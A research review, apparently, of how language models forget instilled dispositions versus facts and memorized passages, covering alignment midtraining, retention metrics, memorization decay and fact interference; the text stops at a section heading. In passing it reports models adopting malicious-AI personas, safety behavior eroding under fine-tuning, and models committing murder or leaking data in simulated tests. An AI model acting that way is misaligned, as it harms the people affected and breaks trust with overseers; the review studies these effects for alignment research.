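# Do Language Models Forget Behavioral Dispositions Differently from Facts and Memorized Text?

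## What are dispositions, facts and memorized text, and what counts as forgetting them?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce prediction errors. Because the same weights hold everything the model has learned, training on new material can damage what it learned earlier. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in 1989 as catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. This is now a practical concern for people who want to give models good values, because some of them teach those values early in training, and the values have to last through all the training that follows.

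### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict general text. Midtraining follows, with a shorter period of training on documents. Post-training then turns the document predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or further training on example responses. Developers often add preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good outputs instead of showing it examples.

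*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) shows how much data each stage of training can use. The team pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents. Next came supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, and finally training on 270,000 preference pairs.

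Values can enter at any of these stages. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. They trained models on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining data and discuss the model's specification, the written account of how it should behave. Two models that then received identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes the general recipe: pretraining-style documents with no user or assistant turns, mixed one to one with ordinary pretraining text, called replay.

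Baines and colleagues give two reasons not to wait until post-training to shape a model's behavior. Developers cannot demonstrate the right behavior for every situation a model will meet, and the demonstrations they do provide often fit more than one motive. For example, a model that always picks the option that is both honest and profitable may have learned to favor either honesty or profit. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also raises the possibility that models trained on internet text full of malicious AIs come to behave like them. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model, one that has not yet had post-training, draws on when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant or another persona. Developers use early documents to try to shift that mix.

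The attempt works only if the shift survives training on the later data, which is much more varied. Most of that data is written without the early values in mind, and some of it may conflict with them. Researchers who study privacy and copyright instead want a model to forget the passwords and book passages it picked up in training, and much of the evidence on forgetting comes from experiments designed around that goal.

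### Three kinds of content

Memorized text is a passage the model can reproduce word for word. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted short passages from Project Gutenberg books into pretraining data. A model has memorized such a passage if it can continue the text exactly from its opening words.

A fact is a single association that can be asked for in many wordings. Hubble's training data contains invented biographies, including one of Dora Sloan from Phoenix, Arizona. A model that has learned this fact can give the city whether it is asked where she was born or has to fill in a blank in a sentence.

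A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. In the main experiment of Baines and colleagues, the model plays a dispatcher who must choose one of five ships for a trading run. The model might be disposed to pick the cheapest crew, or to pick the crew that satisfies a charter of seven rules, even at a higher price. Neither disposition can be found in a single sentence or proved by a single answer.

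A real document can combine several of these kinds. A Hubble biography has a particular wording and nine separate attributes, and Wei and colleagues found that a model may memorize one attribute but miss another from the same text. They also inserted chat logs in which each username had a hidden persona. The models did little better than chance when asked to choose a user's persona from ten candidates. When asked instead which of ten usernames went with a given persona, the larger model reached 34% in the best case, on chats that appeared 64 times. It had learned something about the users from the logs, but only the second question revealed it.

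The documents about the dispatchers' charter teach all three kinds at once. They contain text that can be memorized, and one model trained on them sometimes quoted the charter verbatim while reasoning about a choice, using wording that had appeared only in midtraining. They also teach facts about what the charter's clauses are, and they describe dispatchers acting on the charter, which is the disposition the experimenters wanted. A single question about whether the model "remembers" such a document would combine three things that may fade at quite different rates.

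### How researchers measure each kind

The most sensitive measure of memorized text is likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the passage. Researchers usually report it as a loss, which is lower when the text is more probable. A stricter test gives the model the opening of the passage and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. Privacy researchers often use a version called k-eidetic memorization, in which a string counts as memorized if it occurs in at most k training examples and some prompt makes the model output it. A small k excludes common knowledge, such as a city's zip code.

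These tests can give different results for the same passage. The larger Hubble model had a significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages inserted four times, but the k-eidetic test detected a difference only for passages inserted at least sixteen times. So "forgotten" content may only have dropped below the threshold of the chosen test.

There is also the problem of text that a model could guess without having seen it. In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) (a different Wei) point out that some definitions amount to plain next-token accuracy and so cannot tell memorization from ordinary competence. They favor definitions that compare models trained with and without the example in question:

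mem(x) = E[M(f, x)] − E[M(f′, x)]

Here f is a model trained on data that includes x, f′ is a model trained in the same way without x, M is any measure of performance on x, and E is the average over training runs. Hubble applies roughly this idea at scale. Its "perturbed" models saw the inserted texts a randomly assigned number of times, from 0 to 256, and its "standard" models had the same training without them.

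Testing whether a model knows a fact requires questions that were not in its training data, since otherwise it may answer correctly by reciting text. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, invented facts such as a metal, Zorvathine, that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some of their questions ask for the fact in new words. Others require using it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would hold liquid nitrogen (it would melt). They graded each answer both leniently, accepting any that contained the fact, and strictly, requiring the right conclusion. For reference, the original model scored 4% on lenient grading, and 91% when the fact was in its prompt.

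Recall also depends on how much information the prompt supplies. When a biography appeared 16 times in training, the larger Hubble model recovered personal details almost perfectly if the prompt included most of the rest of the biography, but far less often if it included only the name. At high repetition, models trained on paraphrased biographies did better on the name-only questions than models trained on exact copies. This is decent evidence that learning a fact is separate from learning its wording, so a model may also forget one without the other.

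Dispositions have to be measured as rates. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, and recorded how often the model picked the misaligned one. They averaged over eight prompt formats because wording and answer order can affect the choice. Baines and colleagues counted how often the dispatcher chose the crew the charter required. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) measured whether models committed murder or leaked data in simulated scenarios, which requires another model to judge the transcripts. An earlier judge of theirs had flagged about twice as many murders as it should have, and the size of the error varied across the models they were comparing. A disposition score therefore has a source of uncertainty that an exact-match test on a book passage does not.

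### Four things called forgetting

In its strongest sense, forgetting is erasure, meaning that the weights no longer hold the content and no prompt, probe or short refresher brings it back. Most formal definitions are weaker. The survey by Wei and colleagues includes one from Toneva and colleagues, under which forgetting occurs when a model classifies an example correctly at one training step and wrongly at the next. Under another, from Jagielski and colleagues, an example is forgotten when a privacy attack on it succeeds no more often than a set rate, a given number of steps after the example was last used. Wei and colleagues note that examples with degraded accuracy may still be exposed to such attacks, so an example can meet the first definition but not the second, and a wrong answer does not establish erasure.

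A model has lost access to content when the content is still stored but the usual prompts no longer retrieve it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) study a model that stops recalling old facts, then partly recovers them with no further training on them. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that loss of access to a whole language can turn into erasure. They pretrained a small model on English and French passages, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French had largely disappeared from the model's output well before step 100. If they added French text back to the training data at that point, the model recovered the language immediately. Once its internal representations of French had begun to decay, relearning became much harder.

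Speed of relearning is therefore a useful test for dispositions as well. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a "rehearsal priming effect", in which a model whose safety behavior has weakened under later fine-tuning relearns it faster than it first learned it. Part of the disposition must therefore have remained after the behavior weakened.

Overwriting is loss caused by later data that teaches the opposite. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned their charter-trained dispatcher on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit always meant choosing the same ship. Afterwards, it followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two choices differed. When they replaced 164 of those examples (2%) with ones that favored profit over the charter, it followed the charter in 13% of such cases.

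Later training can weaken a disposition even when the new data doesn't contradict it. De la Fuente and Conmy call it wash-out when harmless training on something unrelated erodes an installed behavior. A plausible cause is interference, in which weight changes made to fit new data damage earlier learning. The terms overwriting and wash-out describe the later data rather than what happened inside the weights, so a model whose disposition was overwritten may have lost it permanently or only stopped showing it.

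Finally, a disposition may stay in place while the situations that trigger it change. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own domain, yet fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers on related gender-equality questions from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. The models had carried good behavior from one context into another where it was wrong. A disposition can also be narrower than its trainer intended. De la Fuente and Conmy used only math problems to train a model to put its final answers in a box, and it boxed about 10% of its answers to other questions. Someone who tested it only on gift advice might conclude that it had forgotten the habit, when it had learned to apply the habit mainly to math.

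### Retention and the matched control

To compare losses across experiments one needs a number for how much of an installed effect remains. The natural choice is the share that survives later training, measured against a matched control, a model that received the same later training but never the content under study:

R = (T₁ − C₁) / (T₀ − C₀)

T is the score of the treated model, which received the content, and C is the score of the control. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark scores before and after the later training. An R of 100% means the whole effect survived, and an R of 0% means the two models now score the same on this test.

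Suppose the control shows a disposition 40% of the time and the treated model shows it 80% of the time, so the installed effect is 40 percentage points. If the treated model's rate is 60% after later training, how much of the effect it has retained depends on what the same training did to the control.

| Control after later training | Treated model after later training | Remaining effect | Retention R |
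|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (unchanged) | 60% | 20 points | 50% |
| 55% (rose) | 60% | 5 points | 12.5% |
| 20% (fell) | 60% | 40 points | 100% |

Someone who compared the treated model with the original 40% would conclude that half the effect survived in every row. In the second row, most of that apparent survival comes from the later training, which pushed the untreated model in the same direction. In the third row, the later training lowered both models equally, so the installed effect fully survived.

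Control models also change during later training. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the untreated model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time before post-training and 34% after it, though the second figure was measured with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct. In Baines and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning directly demonstrated five of the charter's rules. The model midtrained on the charter then followed those five almost perfectly, but so did a control midtrained on unrelated documents. Using a fixed baseline, we would wrongly attribute this result to midtraining, when fine-tuning achieved it alone.

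Fixed baselines are still common, partly because a matched control requires another training run. De la Fuente and Conmy report wash-out as a share of the gap between the installed behavior and the base model. I expect this does little harm, since their later training used the model's own answers to generic prompts, which should change the base model little. O'Neill and colleagues scale the likelihood of each invented fact so that 0 is its value in the original model and 1 is its value just after training on it. This is riskier, because if learning twenty strange facts in a row made the model assign higher likelihood to strange statements in general, the scale would count that increase as memory.

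R can be unreliable even with a matched control. When the original effect is small, R becomes erratic because a little noise in the denominator changes the ratio a lot. O'Neill and colleagues therefore left out facts whose likelihood had barely risen in the first place. If both models score near 100% on a test, R will be near zero even if a harder test would separate them. The scores also have to come from comparable measurements. De la Fuente and Conmy found that a gap of 0.083 between two models shrank to 0.002 when they evaluated both in the same session.

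## How quickly does memorized text fade as training continues?

Memorized text is the easiest kind of content to study because an experimenter can insert a passage a known number of times, compare the model with a matched control trained without it, and test for the exact words. In these experiments, memory of a passage fades once it stops appearing in training, quickly at first and then more slowly. The amount left at the end varies between experiments.

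### How a passage enters the weights

Each time a model trains on a passage, the update makes the passage's tokens slightly more probable. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by re-running the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 0.135% of the tokens replaced by the researchers' own documents. The control was the institute's released run, which otherwise used the same data in the same order. The researchers paired documents of similar source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair at random. One exposure raised a document's log-probability by 0.0221 per token more than its held-out partner's, which makes each token about 2% more probable.

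The partner papers, physics and computer science papers from arXiv that the team never inserted, still gained 0.0421 per token, apparently because the treated model had seen other papers of the same sort. Exposure itself added only 0.0232 for such papers. Without the partners, a comparison of the two models would have attributed the inserted papers' whole gain to memory.

For papers that the team inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

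Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, repeatedly trained models on random strings, which no model can predict from general knowledge. Accuracy first climbed to the level of a random guess among the string's letters and stayed there for several passes, because the models had learned which letters occur but not where. They then learned individual positions, in no particular order, until they could reproduce the whole string. Strings with few distinct letters were easier to guess but took longer to memorize, so a password-like string may be easier to memorize than a repetitive one.

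The Hubble models show how many copies of a passage are needed before the effect is visible. The table gives results from Wei and colleagues for the models trained on 500 billion tokens. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text the model never saw, so 0.5 is chance.

| Copies in training | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
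|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The control model, which saw none of these texts, scored between 0.486 and 0.545 on the same book passages, so the book scores for one and four copies are close to noise. At 16 copies, the larger model has clearly memorized something and the smaller one barely has. The copies were spread across the whole run and the scores come from the end of training, so they already include any forgetting between copies. That forgetting probably helps explain why the same number of copies produced weaker memorization in a 500-billion-token run than in a 100-billion-token run, where less unrelated text separates the copies.

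### Forgetting as the failure of a privacy attack

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) proposed the privacy-attack definition of forgetting mentioned earlier. Under this definition, a training algorithm has forgotten an example if, k steps after training last used it, a privacy attack A succeeds at a rate of at most α. For example, if an attacker guesses whether an example was in the training data and α is 50%, the algorithm has forgotten the example once the attacker does no better than a coin toss.

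To measure this, they trained two models on the same data, gave one of them some extra examples, and continued training both without those examples. At intervals they checked whether the attack could still tell the models apart. For a language model with 110 million parameters, the extra examples were strings of random tokens, with between 1 and 100 copies of each. The measure was exposure:

exposure(s) = log₂|S| − log₂ rank(s)

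Here S is the set of all candidate strings, and rank(s) is the position of the inserted string s when the candidates are sorted from lowest loss to highest. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of candidates an attacker would have to try. The inserted strings reached an exposure of about 2 and fell back to 1, the level expected from guessing, within 10,000 steps. A speech model trained for much longer on its inserted phrases started at an exposure of 14.0, which dropped to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps without the phrases and to roughly 2 after another 40,000.

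Repeated examples lasted longer. In an image classifier, the attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% for examples with ten copies, but was already below 70% after 200 steps for examples with one copy. This may be because precision starts higher for repeated examples and so takes longer to reach any fixed threshold, not because they decay more slowly. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the starting point.

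They also attributed forgetting to randomness in the later data. When the attacker knew the exact order of the training data for a simple classifier, the attack was still 97% accurate after 95 further passes. The weights still held a trace of the example, but an attacker who didn't know the order could not separate it from the effects of later training.

For a toy problem, they proved a version of this. Two runs estimate the average of some normally distributed data by gradient descent. One run sees an example v at the first step and the other sees −v, and both then continue on random samples. After k further steps, the Rényi divergence of order λ between the two runs, a measure of how easily anyone could tell them apart, is at most

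(2λ / k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance of the data. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so each halving takes twice as many steps as the one before. It is larger when v is unusual, which matches their finding that models forget outliers more slowly.

Later work has exposed a weakness in this definition of forgetting. Attacks on language models are poor at detecting ordinary documents that appeared only once in training. Banaei and colleagues found that attacks without a comparison model performed within 0.07 of chance, and that even their best possible comparison model detected only 3.8% of inserted documents at a 1% false-alarm rate. Under the 2022 definition, a model forgets nearly all such documents as soon as it trains on them. Yet 13 matched pairs were enough to detect the same effect with 80% power. The definition is useful for privacy, but a failed attack on one document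 is weak evidence that the model retains nothing from it.

### Is there a floor under forgetting?

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) reported that memorized text fades only to a certain level. They paused training, showed the model a batch of unseen text once, and then resumed training on the usual data. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction given the preceding text. The memorized share of the batch fell quickly, then flattened. They called the lowest share the forgetting baseline and found that it rose with model size across models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

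Repeating the batch several times in a row raised the baseline by about one percentage point in the smallest model. Spacing out the repetitions, or inserting the batch at the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass through the data, changed the baseline by only about a tenth of a point.

Larger models probably do retain somewhat more of what they read, but the experiment does not establish this because its baseline has no matched control. The batch came from the same source as the training data, and a larger model would predict more of its tokens correctly even without having seen it. Recall of the random strings used by Jagielski and colleagues, which a model cannot predict without having seen them, fell back to chance level. The small gain from repetition is better evidence of real retention, since the text and the model size were the same in each condition.

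### Early and late insertion in Hubble

Hubble's timing experiments directly test how much further training affects memorization. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or 48,000 updates. Two models received all the inserted texts in either the first or the second half of training, and the other four received them in a single quarter. A passage with 256 copies therefore appeared about once every 47 updates during its quarter, compared with about once every 190 in the ordinary run.

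Checkpoints were tested every 2,000 updates on two kinds of text, each inserted 256 times into the training data. Wikipedia passages were scored by likelihood, and sentences with a reworded twin were scored by whether the model gave the inserted wording the higher probability. In all four quarter-length runs, both scores rose while the copies were still appearing in training, peaked once the model had seen them all, and then decayed.

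The insertion window made a large difference to the final model:

- After insertion in the first quarter, with 36,000 updates still to come, the final model had not memorized the texts.
- After insertion in the last quarter, the final model had memorized more, and an attacker could extract more, than when the same copies were spread over the whole run.

Even 256 copies did not protect a passage through the remaining three quarters of training. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on memorization, so a weak trace may have survived in the first-quarter model. Because early text tends to fade, they recommend placing sensitive data early in training. Someone who wanted content to last would do the opposite.

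### Measurements from 2026

Banaei and colleagues tracked the decay by scoring every document at 24 checkpoints in both the treated run and its control. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates kept 21% of their peak effect at the end of the stage, after at least 40 billion tokens of later training. This share is an upper bound, because the next checkpoint came on average 495 updates after an insertion, so the measured peak was lower than the true one.

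Given this decay, it is surprising that the time of insertion made little difference to the final model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell steadily to zero over this stage, so the model probably memorized early documents more strongly and then lost more of that memorization. In Hubble the learning rate only fell to a tenth of its maximum, so late texts could still change the model much more. This probably explains most of the difference between the two results, though Hubble also trained from scratch and used many more copies.

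Post-training caused much less forgetting. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and two stages of RL, 89% of the average effect remained. Detection weakened more, with the attack losing about a quarter of its advantage over chance. They scored the documents as plain text, so the result measures what the weights retain rather than whether a chatbot would recite the documents.

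All such measurements are difficult to interpret because the model improves as it trains. Its loss on an old passage can fall because it predicts all text better, even while its memory of that passage fades. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) addresses this by testing a 100-million-parameter model at several points in training on data it had seen a given number of tokens earlier. It tentatively concludes that the degree of memorization does not depend on how capable the model has become, as long as the architecture and optimizer settings stay the same. If that holds for larger models, the number of tokens since exposure is a reasonable basis for comparing early and late training, as long as the learning rate is similar.

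### Why the passage decays

The most likely cause of this forgetting is interference from later updates. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, could also cause it. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) ruled this out for a model that answers searches by generating the identifier of a web page. The model was trained without weight decay and still forgot which identifier went with which page.

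Forgetting increased with the cumulative learning rate, the sum of the learning rates of all updates after the last exposure. A page stayed among the model's top ten answers until that sum reached about 0.29. The model had half forgotten it by 0.42 and forgotten it above about 0.56. These values are specific to that model, and a page identifier is not running text, but the measure should be useful elsewhere. It implies that a thousand updates at a high learning rate cause far more forgetting than a thousand at the low rates near the end of a schedule.

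The researchers also found that text the model initially learned more strongly faded at the same proportional rate. The model learned more per exposure with larger batches, and the resulting curves started higher but ran parallel on logarithmic axes. This supports the interpretation that the model remembers repeated examples longer mainly because its memory of them starts out stronger.

### Strings that fade more slowly, and addresses that come back

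Forgetting also depends on what the model has memorized before. Speicher and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on a series of 1,024-token random strings, with 50 passes over each string before moving to the next. Accuracy on each string dropped as the model learned new ones, but more slowly for strings later in the series. The model also learned later strings faster. When the strings used 26 distinct letters, the first took 29 passes to reach 99% accuracy, and the one learned after 15 others took 8.

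They don't have an explanation for this, but the model may become better at storing this type of string. Unlike ordinary pretraining, the experiment used a narrow format and many consecutive passes, so it does not show that models generally become more resistant to forgetting as they train on more text.

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text to which they had added email addresses from the Enron corpus, each appearing exactly once. They saved the model after each tenth of training, gave it 25,000 short prompts from ordinary web pages, and searched the output for the addresses.

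The set of addresses that Borkar and colleagues could extract kept changing. The model forgot some that it had produced at an earlier checkpoint, and some of those came back later, when new training data shared fragments with them. Other addresses were not extractable just after the model had seen them but became so later, which they call assisted memorization. Late in training, assisted memorization was about three times as common as immediate memorization.

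Assisted memorization might have been a delayed effect of the first exposure. To test this, the researchers used fresh data to repeat the training between an address's appearance and its extraction. Across four addresses with seven attempts each, the address became extractable only about 36% of the time. They then removed text that overlapped with the names in the addresses, and 167 of 177 assisted addresses were no longer extractable. These addresses had not been extractable earlier in training, so the evidence that overlap also makes forgotten addresses extractable again is less direct.

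The later data did not contain the addresses, so the model must have kept part of the association from the single exposure. The fragments may have strengthened what was left until the addresses became extractable. For such a passage, the 2022 definition can give opposite results at different values of k, and a passage that cannot be extracted at one checkpoint may become extractable later.

### One exact string

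Unlike other content, memorized text has only one correct sequence of tokens, so training on a reworded version does not help. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of exam questions, and the models still scored at chance on the original questions. Training on paraphrased biographies preserved personal details much better. Given the rest of a biography, the larger model picked the missing detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies.

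Later training barely rehearses a particular passage, because reworded text does not count as practice. Wei and colleagues searched their corpus of over 500 billion tokens for text matching the passages they planned to insert, and had to remove only 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total. They had chosen several of their sources to avoid such matches, so the rate for popular text is higher. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) separates "recited" sequences, which appear more than five times in training, from "recollected" ones, which appear at most five times. A software license reproduced on thousands of pages is recited, so the model practices it constantly. A paragraph from an obscure novel gets no practice, whereas a fact can get practice from any later document that mentions it, in whatever words.

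## What decides whether a learned fact lasts?

To study how facts fade without such practice, researchers teach a model an invented fact and then train it on something else. Whether the fact lasts depends heavily on the later data, which in one experiment mattered far more than how the model first learned the fact. In some cases that look like forgetting, the model still stores the fact but can't retrieve it.

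### The shape of the forgetting curve

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, from checkpoints saved after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They added invented passages, such as one about a government of Mars, to the ordinary training data. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 updates apart, either as exact copies or reworded each time. Pretraining then continued as normal.

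The test gave the model sentences with a phrase missing and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct phrase. Some sentences were copied from a passage, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine information from several sentences.

The correct phrase became more probable soon after each exposure, then less probable again as training went on. A model therefore builds up a fact from many small gains and loses part of each one before the next arrives. Chang and colleagues measured how much of the total gain was left t steps after its last peak:

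share left(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the correct phrase, "before" means before the first exposure, and the peak is the highest value of ℓ shortly after the last exposure. This measure resembles retention, but it uses a fixed baseline instead of a matched control. The invented passages share a futuristic style, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that style rather than memory of the facts.

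The share left fell along a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps:

share left(t₂) − share left(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

The model thus lost about as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but their formula describes a logarithmic decline, which, unlike a power law, reaches zero after a finite number of steps. They extended the line to estimate that number, and concluded that a model cannot learn a fact whose mentions are further apart, because it loses everything it gained from one mention before the next. This would explain why models know so little about obscure subjects, though the threshold is an extrapolation.

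Exact copies raised the probability of the correct phrase more than paraphrases did, even on the reworded sentences, but the gains from copies faded faster. At the middle checkpoint, the decay constant a on the original sentences was 0.25 for copies and 0.21 for paraphrases. Paraphrases had the lower constant in seven of the nine comparisons across checkpoints and tests. By step 2,000 the two groups had reached a similar level, so paraphrasing slowed forgetting but did not clearly increase how much of the fact the model retained. The gain from combining sentences was the smallest and usually the slowest to fade.

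The settings of the later training also affected the curve. Copies faded more slowly at the last checkpoint, but that difference disappeared when all three checkpoints trained at the same learning rate. This fits the finding that forgetting of memorized text tracks the cumulative learning rate. With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, each exposure had a larger effect, but complete loss was estimated to take dozens of times fewer tokens.

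In an earlier study, *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) concluded that pretraining itself makes models better at retaining what they learn. They taught BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, 23 groups of facts one after another, then repeated the cycle. Networks of the same size without pretraining forgot each group as soon as they learned the next, however often the cycle repeated. Pretrained models also forgot at first, but they kept more after each cycle, and longer pretraining strengthened the effect.

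Chang and colleagues found no such improvement between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Both results could be true if the benefit comes early in pretraining. Cao and colleagues' models still needed repetition to retain the facts, and more recent pretrained models also forget facts they were trained on only briefly.

### How a new fact disturbs an old one

Suppose a model knows that Ada Marsh comes from Boston, and then trains on a sentence saying that Leo Finch comes from Lyon. At first it gives "Lyon" a low probability, so training changes the weights so that the question about Leo's hometown produces an internal state closer to "Lyon". The model uses the same weights for the question about Ada's hometown. Since the two questions differ only in the name, the internal state for Ada's question moves towards "Lyon" too.

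Palit and colleagues worked this out in a small network that stores each fact as a pair. The key stands for the subject and the question, and the value is the answer. Each key is a vector with a shared part and an individual part:

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

All facts share μ, each fact has its own random eᵢ, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state h, from which it reads the answer. While it trains on n new facts, the hidden state of an old fact a moves at the rate

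−(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b ≈ −α · δ̄

where δ_b is the error on new fact b, measured at its hidden state, and δ̄ is the average of these errors. Each new fact adds its own error to the old state, weighted by how much the two keys overlap. The individual parts of the keys are nearly perpendicular, so their contributions are small, vary in sign and mostly cancel. The shared part contributes the same weight α every time.

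The size of the movement therefore depends on whether the new errors point in the same direction. If all the new hometowns are French, every error pushes towards French cities, and the average error stays large. All the old facts then move together in that direction. This common shift makes the model prefer Lyon to Boston, even though it still prefers Boston to Chicago. If the new hometowns come from everywhere, the errors mostly cancel and there is little common shift.

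Training also causes a second kind of movement, because the small individual overlaps do not cancel completely. This fact-specific drift moves each old fact towards the answers of the new facts whose keys most resemble its own. It is slow, but it accumulates and can destroy what distinguishes one old fact from another.

The two kinds of movement may also explain why Chang and colleagues saw a smooth decline. Ordinary pretraining text covers so many subjects that its errors rarely push in the same direction for long, which would leave mostly drift. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of facts should make the decline much more uneven.

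### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues tested the account on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it on two groups of 2,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. Group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people without showing it the old ones again.

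When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly. When they came only from group B's half, recall of group B barely changed at first, but recall of group A collapsed to 12%. Recall of group A then partly recovered, even though the model was still training only on the new people, and later declined slowly. When recall of group A was lowest, the model still ranked the correct answer first within group A's half for 86% of the group A facts.

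They then calculated the average shift in the model's output scores across the group A facts and subtracted it from the scores for each fact. The collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained. In a second transformer, which included the feedforward layers that most language models have, the subtraction raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%.

The old facts recover because of normalization, a standard operation that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. At first, the model's guesses about the new people are wrong, and a large common shift helps because rescaling then shrinks those guesses. Once the model has learned the individual answers, the shift causes them to shrink too, so training reduces it and the old facts become readable again. In the small network without normalization, the old facts never recovered.

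The timing fits this explanation. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the bottom of the collapse from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. That percentage was higher with fewer new facts. A higher learning rate also made the collapse deeper.

In 2023, Cao and colleagues described a similar "memory collapse", in which earlier facts seemed to vanish but quickly returned when the model learned an unrelated type of fact. The 2026 experiments confirm that such collapses can reverse, although in those experiments the model recovered while continuing to train on the same new facts.

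### The test on OLMo 2

A pretrained language model's answers are not neatly divided, so Palit and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B. They tracked 422 real facts, 87% of which the model got right at the start, and fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers did not overlap with the old ones. One run used invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. The other used real products and their manufacturers, which the model had not known.

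When the model learned facts about invented people, its recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined. When it learned facts about real products, recall kept falling even after it had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues think this is because an invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, while the type of product suggests the type of manufacturer. On their account, the common shift stays useful for the products, so training never reverses it. If they are right, the regularities that help a model learn new facts also keep the old ones hidden. However, the two sets of new facts differ in other ways too, and the experiment used only one model.

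They also tried to remove the shift directly. At several points during fine-tuning, they took the total change in each weight matrix since the start, removed its largest component (the top singular direction), and tested the edited model. The removed component made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

| New facts | Fine-tuning steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts recalled after the edit |
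|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The edit restored old facts without teaching the model anything, so those facts must still have been in the weights. Removing a random component of the same size instead changed nothing.

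But the edit also removed some of what the model had learned about the new facts, so it might just have returned the model to an earlier point in training. To check, they compared the edited and unedited models at points where both knew the same number of new facts. For the real products, when both knew 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%. When both knew 66%, the figures were 79% and 72%. The edit therefore does more than undo some of the training, but by the end its advantage is only 7 percentage points.

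### Which later data does the most harm

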